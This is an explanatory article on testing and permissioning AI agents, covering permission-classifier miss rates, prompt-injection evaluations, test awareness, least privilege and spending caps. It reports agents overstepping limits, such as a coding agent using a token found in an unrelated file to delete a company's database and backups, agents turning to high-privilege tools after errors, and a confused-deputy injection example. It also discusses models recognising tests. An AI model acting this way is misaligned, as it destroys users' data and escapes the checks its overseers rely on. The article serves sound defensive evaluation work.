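Reviewers should question published figures in the same way. Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate for Claude Code's permission classifier, which is about nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, and it accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. If people and the classifier tend to overlook the same things, the true miss rate is higher than 17%.

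Repeated runs can make a sample look larger than it is. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tested 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and ran each scenario ten times. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4%. But if a model that resists a scenario once will nearly always resist it again, the evaluation has only 72 independent results, and the bound is 3 ÷ 72, or about 4%.

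The truth may lie between these. Statisticians describe the similarity of repeated runs with a correlation, ρ, and calculate an effective sample size:

effective cases = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 720 runs are worth about 131 independent cases, and the bound is about 2.3%. When every run has the same result, the data cannot be used to estimate ρ, so a careful reviewer would use 4%. The evaluation's results for other agents could help with the estimate. Attempts against a rival agent, OpenAI's Codex in its equivalent mode, succeeded 42 times out of 720 (5.83%). Those successes might come from five scenarios that worked nearly every time or from 42 scenarios that each worked once. The article does not break them down by scenario, and the reviewer of a similar test should ask for that breakdown.

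The zero is also weak evidence about auto mode itself. With the permission checks switched off, the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attackers who tuned theirs against the current models might do better.

### How auto mode could miss both 17% and 81%

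In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode from outside Anthropic and got a far worse result. They wrote 128 requests covering four kinds of software maintenance. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open exactly what the agent should act on, how much it might affect or how risky the work was. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

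The classifier did not check 36.8% of the 253 actions, because they were edits inside the user's own project. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a republished summary of the study, reports that auto mode stopped 27 of the 142 unauthorised actions. Together with the percentages in the paper, these counts imply that 51 of the 115 misses bypassed the classifier. It checked the other 91 unauthorised actions and missed 64, or 70.3%.

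That is still four times Anthropic's figure, most likely because of the choice of cases. Suppose, using invented rates, that the classifier misses 10% of plain overreach and 70% of overreach that follows an ambiguous request. The same classifier would then miss about 17% of cases in a set where 12% are ambiguous, and 70% in a set where all are. Ji and colleagues also attribute the gap to a different workload, not to an error by Anthropic.

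They also describe the 17% as a rate for production traffic, which is not quite right because people selected the 52 cases behind it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) quotes the 17% and the 81% in successive sentences, so a reader could easily mistake them for competing measurements of the same quantity. Neither figure is the miss rate a particular company should expect.

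Results also varied within the stress test. According to BestHub, auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object and 77.6% when it covered a broad group. The false alarm rate rose from 9.2% on low-risk tasks to 34.8% on high-risk ones. The labels add some uncertainty, since a language model labelled which actions were unauthorised and people verified the results. Because the requests are ambiguous by design, two careful people might disagree about many of the labels.

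How much a user should worry about the 81% depends on how often real requests are ambiguous, and there is some reason to think they often are. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off limits. In its opening example, someone casually asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were rubbish. Three of the agents also deleted a backup of the user's credentials. One example can't establish a rate, but people make requests like this every day.

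A company considering auto mode could sort a few hundred of its own employees' instructions into clear and ambiguous, then weight the miss rates by each group's share. It would need rates for the current version, because both figures date from spring 2026 and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

### Where the cases come from

The organisation's own records are the most obvious source of test cases. OpenAI's deployment simulation method replays past conversations with a new model before release and counts how often that model misbehaves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tried the method on four models in the GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at any data from real use.

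The results are the best available evidence that a stress set cannot replace a representative one. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common with the new model, deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a summary on the Alignment Forum. A baseline built from challenging prompts was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also reports the size of the errors for categories with large changes. Deployment simulation had smaller errors than predictions based on the previous model's real rates in 8 of 11 categories, and smaller errors than the challenging prompts in all four categories where that comparison was possible. These comparisons cover few categories, and OpenAI was testing its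 own method on its own models.

OpenAI still considers targeted tests better for rare but severe risks, and replayed traffic better for misbehaviour above a certain frequency. A replay of 10,000 conversations may contain only one instance, or none, of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000.

The retailer could replay last quarter's refund requests in the same way, but this gets harder as the conversations get longer. If the agent asks for a photograph when the human clerk asked for the order number, the record does not show how the customer would have replied. The retailer would have to invent the reply or score only the agent's first step. It would also have to simulate the order and payment systems as they were on the day of each request.

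People who have done the work are a second source of test cases. A fraud investigator can describe schemes that appear only a few times a year, and a clerk may remember a customer who returned a different kettle from the one they bought. These cases belong in the stress set because people tend to remember unusual cases and forget routine ones.

The third source is a language model, which can write scenarios for very little money per case. Tuan and Sanyal tested how well this works for regulated businesses. They generated 1,800 test scenarios by prompting a model in four ways, for five combinations of industry and country. They then checked the scenarios against 125 legal requirements and planted 25 faults in agents to see whether the tests would detect them.

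| What the model received | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Invented customer types combined with kinds of test | 33% | 53% |
| Passages of text about the industry and its rules | 45% | 57% |
| A structured description of the industry and its rules | 48% | 40% |

Tuan and Sanyal favour the structured description, which clearly beat the invented customer types on coverage (48.3% against 33.1%). Its leads over the simplest prompt and the passages of text were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, which guards against chance differences. It also had the lowest score for detecting faults, though these differences were not significant either. When two other models wrote the scenarios, those based on the structured description detected 51% and 56% of faults.

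All four methods left more than half of the requirements untested, which matters more to a reviewer than how the methods rank. The methods also missed different requirements. In Vietnamese banking, tests generated from the passages of text covered 15 of the 25 requirements and those from the structured description covered 14, but together they covered 18. Only the passages produced a test of customer identity checks, and only the structured description produced one of cash reporting. A team that generates scenarios should therefore use more than one method and list the requirements with at least one test beside each.

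The study has a weakness, which its authors acknowledge, in that the same model wrote and judged the main set of scenarios, and one author designed both the structured description and the checklist. Even without this weakness, high coverage would not make the scenarios representative, because thirty generated scenarios don't show how often each situation arises. The team still has to get that from real traffic.

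Generated and invented test cases can miss faults that real data exposes, as happened at Tuan and Sanyal's Vietnamese bank. The screening agent ran there in shadow mode, processing real cases without its decisions taking effect. It handled 27 new customers correctly but missed the two sanctions matches whose names had lost their accents. Even 27 correct cases in a row would not have ruled out a failure rate of about 11%. More importantly, a tester who typed names without accents could have run thousands of cases without triggering the fault. Test data needs the same accents, spelling mistakes, blurred photographs and half-empty fields as real data. At the retailer, a similar fault might stop the agent from recognising that two accounts belong to one customer, and so hide a repeated claim.

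### Confirming a weakness on new cases

Once a team has test results, it will look for the types of request that the agent handles badly, but some of the poor results will be due to chance. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% for every type of product, and the retailer divides 1,000 test cases into 20 product types with 50 cases each. There is about an 85% chance that at least one type will show a failure rate of 4% or more. The team might then spend a month improving how the agent handles that type, and see the rate fall on the next test even if the work achieved nothing.

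In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a safeguard. They split the tasks in two before running any. On the first half, they choose the best version of the agent and search for a mix of tasks that weakens its advantage. They define the mix only by facts known before the agent starts, such as which tools a task needs. They then fix these choices and repeat the comparison on the second half.

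Researchers split 80 customer-service tasks from a public benchmark into two groups of 40 and ran three versions of an agent twice on each task, for 480 runs in total. With one model, a version that planned its work and checked the result beat the basic agent by 3.75 percentage points on the first 40 tasks but had no advantage on the other 40. The agents' apparent weak spots also changed when the researchers resampled the tasks, so the researchers made no claim about them. A team that had used all 80 tasks at once might have adopted the more complicated agent without any benefit.

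The experiment used only forty tasks, so it had little chance of confirming a modest but real difference, and Xu and colleagues say that it does not prove the versions equal. In a simulation with 200 tasks and a weakness they had planted, the procedure found and confirmed the weakness 64.6% of the time. Greater protection against false discoveries means that a team will miss some real differences unless it collects more cases. Xu and colleagues warn that repeating the same tasks cannot replace adding new ones, just as running 72 scenarios ten times does not produce 720 cases.

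If the results on toaster requests look bad, the retailer's team should collect 300 new toaster requests and test only those. It would expect about three failures if the true failure rate were 1%, and about twelve if it were 4%.

A severe failure does not need to be confirmed on new cases. If the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger even once, the retailer knows that this can happen and should fix it. New cases are necessary only for claims about how often something happens or which version is better.

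Fresh cases also show whether a repair works. Apollo Research, the safety company whose attacks on auto mode appear in the previous section, gave Anthropic one set of attacks to learn from and withheld another. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo ran the withheld set. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied, so the withheld set is better evidence that the repair works on new attacks.

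### When the test itself is wrong

A test case may fail because the test itself is faulty. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) examines this for tasks in which the facts change while the agent is working. In one, an agent books a clinic appointment, and the clinic moves the session to another location after the agent has read the details. If the test records a failure, the agent may have neglected to check for changes. But the change may also have happened too early, the new information may never have reached the agent, or the grader may have scored a correct booking as wrong.

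Their framework checks for these possibilities before and after each run. During development they found 11 defects in it, seven of them after they had already scored at least one run with the faulty code. To test the finished checks, they had another AI system design and build damaged run records, which a sound evaluation should refuse to count as valid. The framework caught 25 of the 39 damaged records and counted 12 as clean. It also rejected three of 16 undamaged ones. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected answers but report the original score. A simple log check caught only four of the 39, so these error rates come from an unusually careful evaluation.

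Grading errors distort test results most when failures are rare. Suppose the retailer's automatic grader misses a quarter of the agent's failures and wrongly fails 1% of its correct decisions. If the true failure rate is 1.04%, the reported rate will be about 1.8%, and more than half of the reported failures will be false. The remedy is to have a person read every reported failure, about 18 in a test of 1,000 cases, and a random sample of the passes. The reviewer can also run the grader on transcripts she knows to be good or bad and check whether it grades them correctly.

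When a language model does the grading, overlooked failures may be the more common problem. In a joint exercise in July 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025), government bodies from nine jurisdictions used two language models to grade agents' behaviour in nine languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two models disagreed with human annotators about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient than people in most languages. In a separate part of the exercise, agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the hacking tasks they failed, which may have made them look less capable than they were.

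Graders have improved since then. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, a benchmark from October 2026, reports that its graders agreed with a human on every sampled judgement about whether the agent had completed its task, and on 97% of those about authorisation. The remaining disagreements were over borderline actions, which a grader could mark as within scope when a person read the user's permission more narrowly. People also disagree with each other about these cases, so the retailer's team should settle the wording of the operating envelope before concluding that the grader is at fault.

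The clinic experiment also suggests that a realistic test set needs facts that change during the task. Claude Opus 5 booked the right location in none of 16 cases when nothing drew its attention to the change, in two when a reminder linked to the original record, and in 15 when the screen showed the new location. In a similar insurance task, where the instructions referred to the policy in force at approval, it succeeded in all ten cases without help. Most test sets keep the facts fixed, so they would reveal none of this. At the retailer, an employee might refund an order by telephone after the agent has read the order record but before it proposes its own refund. A test set in which nobody else changes the orders can't show whether the agent would issue a second refund.

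### Whether the agent can tell that it is a test

If an agent behaves more carefully when it detects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low, and running more cases will not correct it. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people test software, so a customer called John Smith with order number TEST-001 is an obvious clue.

In OpenAI's work on deployment simulation, models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and more often in traditional evaluations. That is a good reason to build tests from real requests. The result does not show how much recognition changes behaviour, since a model may notice that it is in a test and carry on as usual. UK AISI says only that realistic tasks and tools may make recognition less likely.

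The reviewer can check for clues with little effort. She takes 50 real requests and 50 test cases, removes personal details from both, shuffles them and asks a person or a language model to sort them. Someone guessing will get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time. If the sorter does that well, the reviewer should ask what gave the test cases away. The exercise also picks up differences unrelated to test recognition, such as test messages that are always grammatical or always about a single order.

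She should examine the tools as well as the messages. A shop with six products, a payment system that answers instantly and an inbox with no other mail would reveal the test as much as a strange order number would. If the team copies the live systems more closely, she should check again that the copy cannot send real money or email.

### When real use changes

A test set that matched real use in January may not match it in June, partly because the mix of requests may change. If disputed requests rise from 30% to 40% of traffic after Christmas, the refund agent's expected failure rate rises from 1.04% to 1.32%, even though the agent handles each type of request as well as before. The retailer can calculate this from the new shares without running any more tests.

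Failure rates within a type can also change, since fraudsters may find a new story or the supplier may replace the model, and the retailer then has to test again. Results can be out of date by the time they are published. Trajectory Labs compared Claude Code and Codex as they stood on 17 July. According to a footnote in Anthropic's article of 7 August, OpenAI had released a new version of the Codex safeguard the week before, which could change the results.

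The reviewer can ask the retailer to sort a few hundred random requests by type each month and recalculate the expected failure rate. The team should also regularly add a random sample of recent requests to the test set and remove the oldest ones. It should move any case it has used to fix the agent into a separate set for checking whether old faults have returned. Such a case no longer helps to estimate how often the agent fails, because the team has made sure that the agent passes it.

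A rising share of requests that fit no existing type is a particularly useful warning, because the reweighting formula has no failure rate for them.

### Whether any test set can represent open-ended use

The workshop at Brookings and *Agent Risk Management* both doubted that tests can represent the real world. The case for that view is strong where people can ask an agent for anything, because the number of possible tasks has no limit, each may need a different combination of tools, and users change what they ask for once they learn what the agent can do. Xu and colleagues accept part of this view, since they confine their method to the types of task in the benchmark and make no claim about others.

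OpenAI's results are the best evidence that a test set can represent varied real use. People use its models for almost every purpose, yet replaying past conversations still gave informative predictions of how often a new model would misbehave. But the method needs a large record of earlier use by similar people. A company launching its first agent has no such record, and a new tool may attract requests that nobody made before.

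An organisation can estimate how much of its real use the test set leaves out. Using a method devised by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, it counts the types of case that appear exactly once in a random sample and divides by the sample size. The result estimates the share of future cases that will belong to unseen types. If 20 of the retailer's 1,000 sampled requests are each the only one of their type, about 2% of future requests will be of an unseen type. If the agent failed on all of them, which is the worst case, its failure rate would be about 3% instead of 1.04%.

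For a general assistant, the same calculation might show that 40% of requests are of unseen types. A pass rate from the remaining 60% would then be weak evidence of how the assistant handles requests overall. The percentage depends on how finely requests are divided into types, so the reviewer should try a coarse and a fine division and check whether the conclusion holds.

A test set can therefore usually represent real use for an agent with one job and years of records, but rarely for a general assistant in its first months. An organisation can also make its test set more representative by limiting what the agent handles. If the retailer's agent passes every unfamiliar request to a person, staff spend time on the unseen 2%, but few of those requests lead to wrong refunds. This depends on the agent being able to identify unfamiliar requests.

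Even for an agent with one job, these estimates don't cover deliberate fraud, because they assume that next month's requests will resemble last month's. A fraudster who finds a story that works will repeat it until it stops working, so something that happened once in 10,000 requests can happen 300 times in a day. No sample of past requests can give the retailer a rate for that, so it has to decide how much the agent could pay out before anyone noticed.

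## Whether the agent is allowed to do too much

The refund agent's permissions mostly determine how much it could pay out before anyone noticed. The maximum loss is the same for a careful agent and a gullible one if the payment system accepts the same refunds from both.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, pairs it with complete mediation, another principle from the 1975 paper. Under complete mediation, a system checks access at the point of use. For the refund agent, that means the payment system checks every refund, even after the agent has logged in.

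Agents make the principle harder to apply. An ordinary program follows steps that its engineers wrote, so they can list what it needs. An agent's sequence of tool calls is not fixed in advance, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, and it depends partly on text from outsiders. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) adds that one language model can do the work of many programs, so no single short list of permissions suits it. An agent typically has the same access to all its tools, including those the current task doesn't need.

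### Five levels of least privilege

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, divides least privilege for agents into five levels. The table applies them to the refund agent.

| Level | What the reviewer asks | Too broad | Narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools can the agent see? | Tools for changing prices and addresses, as well as its own | The order, refund and email tools |
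| Invocation | Does this step need this tool? | The refund tool is available from the first message | The refund tool appears once the agent has found a delivered order |
| Argument | Which values does the tool accept? | Any order, amount or card | This customer's order, up to the price paid, to the original card |
| Data | How much does the tool return? | The whole customer record | The item, price, delivery date and earlier refunds |
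| Delegation | What does the agent pass to other agents? | A sub-agent that examines photographs can also pay refunds | The sub-agent receives a photograph and returns a description |

An organisation that only shortens the list of tools has dealt with one of five levels. Surapani and colleagues warn that this leaves each remaining tool as powerful as before. Most of the retailer's money is at risk at the argument level, because an agent with only three tools can still lose a large sum if one of them accepts any amount.

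Problems with delegation are harder to see because every component can work correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

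Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested restrictions at the invocation level. They built a gate that shows the agent a risky tool only when the tool is a necessary next step and a trusted source has confirmed a required fact, such as the recipient of an email. They planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read. The agent in the main test was a simple program that followed those instructions whenever it could see the tool they named.

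When the agent could see all 100 tools, 26 of them risky, every attack succeeded. With the gate, the agent saw an average of about 0.2 risky tools at each step, and no attack succeeded. A filter that showed only the necessary next tools, without considering risk, let through 25% of attacks. Tests with seven real language models gave the same success rates of 25% with this filter and zero with the gate.

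The zero follows from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that isn't available. It also depends on keeping outsiders' text from setting the required facts. If an email could mark its own recipient as confirmed, the protection would fail. The gate doesn't block tool calls with bad arguments, so once the refund tool was available, the refund agent could still refund the wrong order.

The reviewer should therefore ask where each check takes place. According to Surapani and colleagues, checks close to the model have more information about the task but are easier to bypass, while checks close to the resource are stronger but have less information. The retailer's payment system can reliably reject a refund above the purchase price, but it cannot check whether the customer ever complained about the kettle.

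### Shells and script interpreters

A list of permitted actions does little to limit an agent if it includes using a shell, which carries out typed commands, or an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives. Suppose the retailer lets its agent run Python to add up refunds. The agent could also use Python to read every file its account can open, call the payment system directly or delete a folder. Blocking the shell's delete command would not prevent this deletion, because Python code can delete the same files.

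When an agent has a shell or an interpreter, the reviewer should set the list aside and check which files the agent's account can open, which network addresses it can reach and which credentials it can access. A sandbox, which confines a program to part of a computer, can limit all of these. But as Surapani and colleagues note, a sandbox can't detect whether the user wanted a particular email sent.

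Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. It says that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python that are "essentially equivalent in practice".

The wording doesn't make clear what the 5% and 43% are percentages of. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule in effect allowed everything. If they are percentages of the users who wrote rules, about 24% of all users in effect allowed everything. At some point, 62% of users had also switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

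These figures show which settings developers use, not whether those settings caused harm. A developer who switches off the checks on a disposable virtual machine may be acting sensibly. Anthropic also published the figures to support its own alternative, auto mode, which ignores such broad rules while it is on. The figures are still a good reason to distrust a policy document. If an organisation says its developers approve each command, the reviewer should check a sample of their settings files.

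### Harmless tools that combine

Checking each tool separately would miss the address leak, because the refund agent is allowed to use both the order tool and the email tool, and the leak becomes possible only when it combines them. Surapani and colleagues want checks that account for earlier steps, so that an agent can't freely send email after reading a sensitive file. They found few working examples, and they name limiting what an agent can combine as one of the main unsolved problems.

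The reviewer can find many of these combinations with a table that lists the tools that bring in private data down one side and the tools that send out information or money along the top. Each cell is a possible leak. If an agent has five tools of the first kind and four of the second, the table has 20 cells, and each new tool for sending something out adds five more. Cells where outsiders can also put text in front of the agent need attention first, because outsiders can try to trigger those combinations on purpose.

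Restricting either tool in a pair is enough to prevent the leak. For example, if the retailer limits the order tool to the logged-in customer's orders, the agent never receives another customer's address and so can't leak it by email.

Permissions can also combine across agents, which is the subject of *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026). Suppose a second agent at the retailer can change the email address on an account. A fraudster could persuade it to replace a customer's address with the fraudster's, then ask the refund agent about an order, and the refund agent would send the order details to the new address. A separate review of each agent's permissions would miss this, so the reviewer should ask which other agents can change the data that the agent under review relies on.

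### Whether agents choose the narrower tool

Broad permissions would matter less if agents used them only when necessary. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether they do in June with 11 language models and 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with more than the task needed. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager, either through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database, which bypassed the usual validation. Any of the six tools could complete the task, but the first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error.

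The researchers counted how often an agent used a high-privilege tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only five tasks, but it turned to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 tasks after trying two.

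Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not stop it from using excessive privilege. One such method cut a small Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of excessive privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's use of excessive privilege to 27%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested a simpler remedy in October. They ran the same 544 tasks on eight models, for 27,456 runs in total. In some runs, each tool's description ended with a label such as "administer, cost 8/10". In others, they instructed the agent to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after an error. Some runs had both.

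Labels reduced the early use of high-privilege tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant labels in the same format, which gave response times, did not reduce it for any model. But this measure ignores an agent that tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a high-privilege one, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second call. On four of the six models where labels clearly reduced early use, most of the reduction came from agents that used the high-privilege tool later instead. The table shows a stricter measure for the five larger models, the share of tasks they finished without any high-privilege tool.

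| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Claude and Kimi scored low for different reasons. Without help, Kimi used a high-privilege tool in 87.3% of tasks and Claude in 7.9%. Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, which was safe but left the task unfinished.

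Both studies used simulated tools with scripted errors, and real tools rarely offer three equally good alternatives, so the percentages can't be used to predict how often the refund agent would overreach. Newer models may also do better. But Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels and instructions can only supplement enforcement, and the table supports this. Even with the best combination, four of the five models left the task unfinished or finished it with excessive privilege about half the time or more.

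Anthropic describes a similar case from its own work. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action.

The reviewer should include errors in her own tests because they had such a large effect in these studies. She can make the refund tool time out and see what the agent tries next. If it tries an administrator's tool and the tool responds, the retailer should remove the agent's access to that tool.

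### Permissions nobody uses

The reviewer can measure excess permissions by running the agent for a trial period and counting the permissions it never uses:

unused share = permissions never used ÷ permissions granted

Suppose the refund agent's account has 24 permissions, and the agent uses nine of them during a month. That leaves 15 unused, or about 63%. The retailer should remove each of the 15 unless someone can explain what it is for.

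Some unused permissions are necessary, but only rarely. If one request in 10,000 needs a permission, a one-month trial has a 37% chance of including no such request. Over three months, the chance falls to 5%. The retailer can remove a permission sooner if it can restore it quickly and the agent passes any case that needs the permission to a person until then.

A low unused share can also be misleading. If the account has one permission called "administer orders" and the agent uses it every day to read orders, the unused share is zero, even though the permission may also let the agent delete them. The reviewer should divide permissions as finely as the system allows and compare the range of values the agent used with the range it could have used. A refund tool that accepts $5,000 when the largest real refund was $290 is too broad, however often the agent uses it.

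The fact that an agent used a permission also doesn't prove that the agent needed it, as the experiments with temporary errors showed. For every powerful permission in the log, the reviewer should check whether a narrower one would have been enough.

### The largest loss before anyone can intervene

A second measure puts a price on the permissions that remain:

largest loss = actions per hour × loss per action × hours before someone stops the agent

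If the refund agent can pay one $200 refund a second and nobody stops it for an hour, it can lose 3,600 × $200, or $720,000. A cap of 20 refunds an hour reduces this to $4,000. The calculation doesn't depend on why the agent fails, so it covers fraud, a faulty update and an unforeseen loop.

The reviewer should check each number in the formula. The $200 is the cost of a typical harmful refund, but the largest loss depends on the largest refund the payment system accepts. If the limit is $300, the two results become $1,080,000 and $6,000. If the system doesn't limit the refund amount, the formula has no upper bound, and the reviewer should report this as a finding.

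A cap of 20 refunds an hour may also be too low. The agent handles about 14 requests an hour on average, but if 80% of them arrive during 12 daytime hours, it receives about 22 an hour in that period, and the cap would delay honest customers almost every day. A cap of 40 would rarely delay them and would limit losses to $8,000 an hour at $200 a refund.

The hour assumed for a response is often the least certain number. If a fault begins in the evening and nobody looks until morning, a cap of 40 refunds an hour still allows $96,000 in losses over 12 hours. The retailer normally pays about $15,000 in refunds a day, so it could add a limit of $20,000 in any 24 hours. The reviewer can test the response time by having a test copy of the agent issue refunds at an unusual rate, with no real money, and timing how long staff take to notice, find someone with the authority to act, and stop it. She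 should confirm that stopping the agent also stops refunds already in the queue.

Caps should apply to the retailer's payment account as a whole. If the retailer runs ten copies of the agent, each with its own cap of 40, the largest possible loss is ten times as high as under one shared cap of 40.

### Actions that nobody can undo

A cap on the number of actions does not protect against a single action that does all the damage. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. The founder, Jer Crane, posted an account, which Raj quotes at length in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*.

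According to Crane, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it found that a credential did not match. It searched for another and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway, its cloud provider, also accepted it for deleting storage. The agent then deleted the database and its backups with one call, which took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that customers lost reservations and some could not find the records of people arriving to collect cars.

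When Crane questioned the agent, it replied that it had guessed and had broken its rules. This confession, which news reports emphasized, is weak evidence because a language model will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The token is better evidence because its permissions were far broader than its purpose required, and the agent could read the file that contained it. As in the experiments, the agent hit an error and turned to more powerful access.

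Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware quotes the company explaining that deletions made from its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while those made through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both, and said it would reassess how precisely customers can restrict a token's permissions. With the delay in place, the same mistake would have caused an outage instead of an apparent loss of data.

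Earlier in 2026, Claude Code deleted the database behind DataTalks.Club, a course platform. The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* how it ran a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys whole sets of servers and databases. He was moving a second website to the cloud and wanted both sites to share infrastructure. Claude had advised against this, but Grigorev thought separate setups were not worth the trouble, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which led the software to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. The command also removed the recovery snapshots, though Grigorev eventually restored the database.

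Human mistakes contributed to both incidents, and two cases can't show how often such incidents happen. But in both, the agent could delete the backups along with the data. A reviewer can check in an afternoon whether the agent's credentials, or any others it can find, allow it to delete a backup. She should also have the team restore a backup, because an untested one may not work.

Iyer and Babu rate a tool's risk by how hard its effects are to undo. Tools that only read are low risk, and tools that make reversible changes are medium risk. Tools are high risk if their effects are irreversible or visible to outsiders, or if they transfer money. When two people disagree about a tool, it gets the higher rating. The refund agent's order tool is low risk, and its refund and email tools are high risk.

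An organisation can sometimes lower the risk without removing the tool. If the retailer held every refund for 24 hours before paying it, staff who discovered a fault within a day could cancel all the refunds it had caused. Honest customers would wait a day longer for their money.

### The case for broader permissions

People buy agents to handle situations that nobody planned for, and every limit will sometimes stop an agent from doing something useful. Suppose the retailer restricts the order tool to the order number that the customer gives, and the agent has to pass 3% of requests to staff because the customer gave the wrong number. If each takes $10 of staff time, the restriction costs $3,000 a month and would have to prevent 15 harmful refunds a month to pay for itself.

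Iyer and Babu's gate shows how a small error in tuning can cause such false denials. The gate scores each route to a goal and chooses the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A reversible change has a risk of 1 and an irreversible one a risk of 4, and λ sets how heavily risk counts in a route's score. The gate selects the route with the lower score. A safe route of six steps scores 6 and a single irreversible step scores 1 + 4λ, so the gate selects the safe route when λ is above 1.25. With λ at 2, the agent completed every task. With λ at 0.5, the gate often selected the short, risky route and then withheld the tool because nobody had authorised it. Half of the tasks that needed a risky tool failed.

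A strict policy can also leave an agent with more access than a moderate one would, if people work around it. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy controls drive teams to run unregistered agents with shared keys, and that constant approval requests lead people to grant broad permissions and have the system remember them. Anthropic reports that Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. This is a supplier's account of a satisfied customer, but the settings data suggest that such workarounds are common.

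One of the three main replies from supporters of least privilege is to make permissions temporary. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends access that is narrow, temporary and easy to revoke. The refund agent could get access to a customer's older orders for ten minutes when a claim required it. But it is hard to decide when a claim requires it. If the model decides, a fraudster may persuade it to grant access. If a person decides, they have to remember every time. OpenAI relies on this when it advises users to enable only the connectors a task needs. Access can also expire halfway through a task or outlast it. In Iyer and Babu's test, the seven real models used about 17% more tokens (units of text) with the gate than with the simpler filter, mainly because of extra authorisation steps.

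Spending caps are less disruptive, because a cap set well above normal use almost never stops an honest customer. But ten false $200 refunds a day would cost the retailer $60,000 a month without reaching either the hourly or the daily limit.

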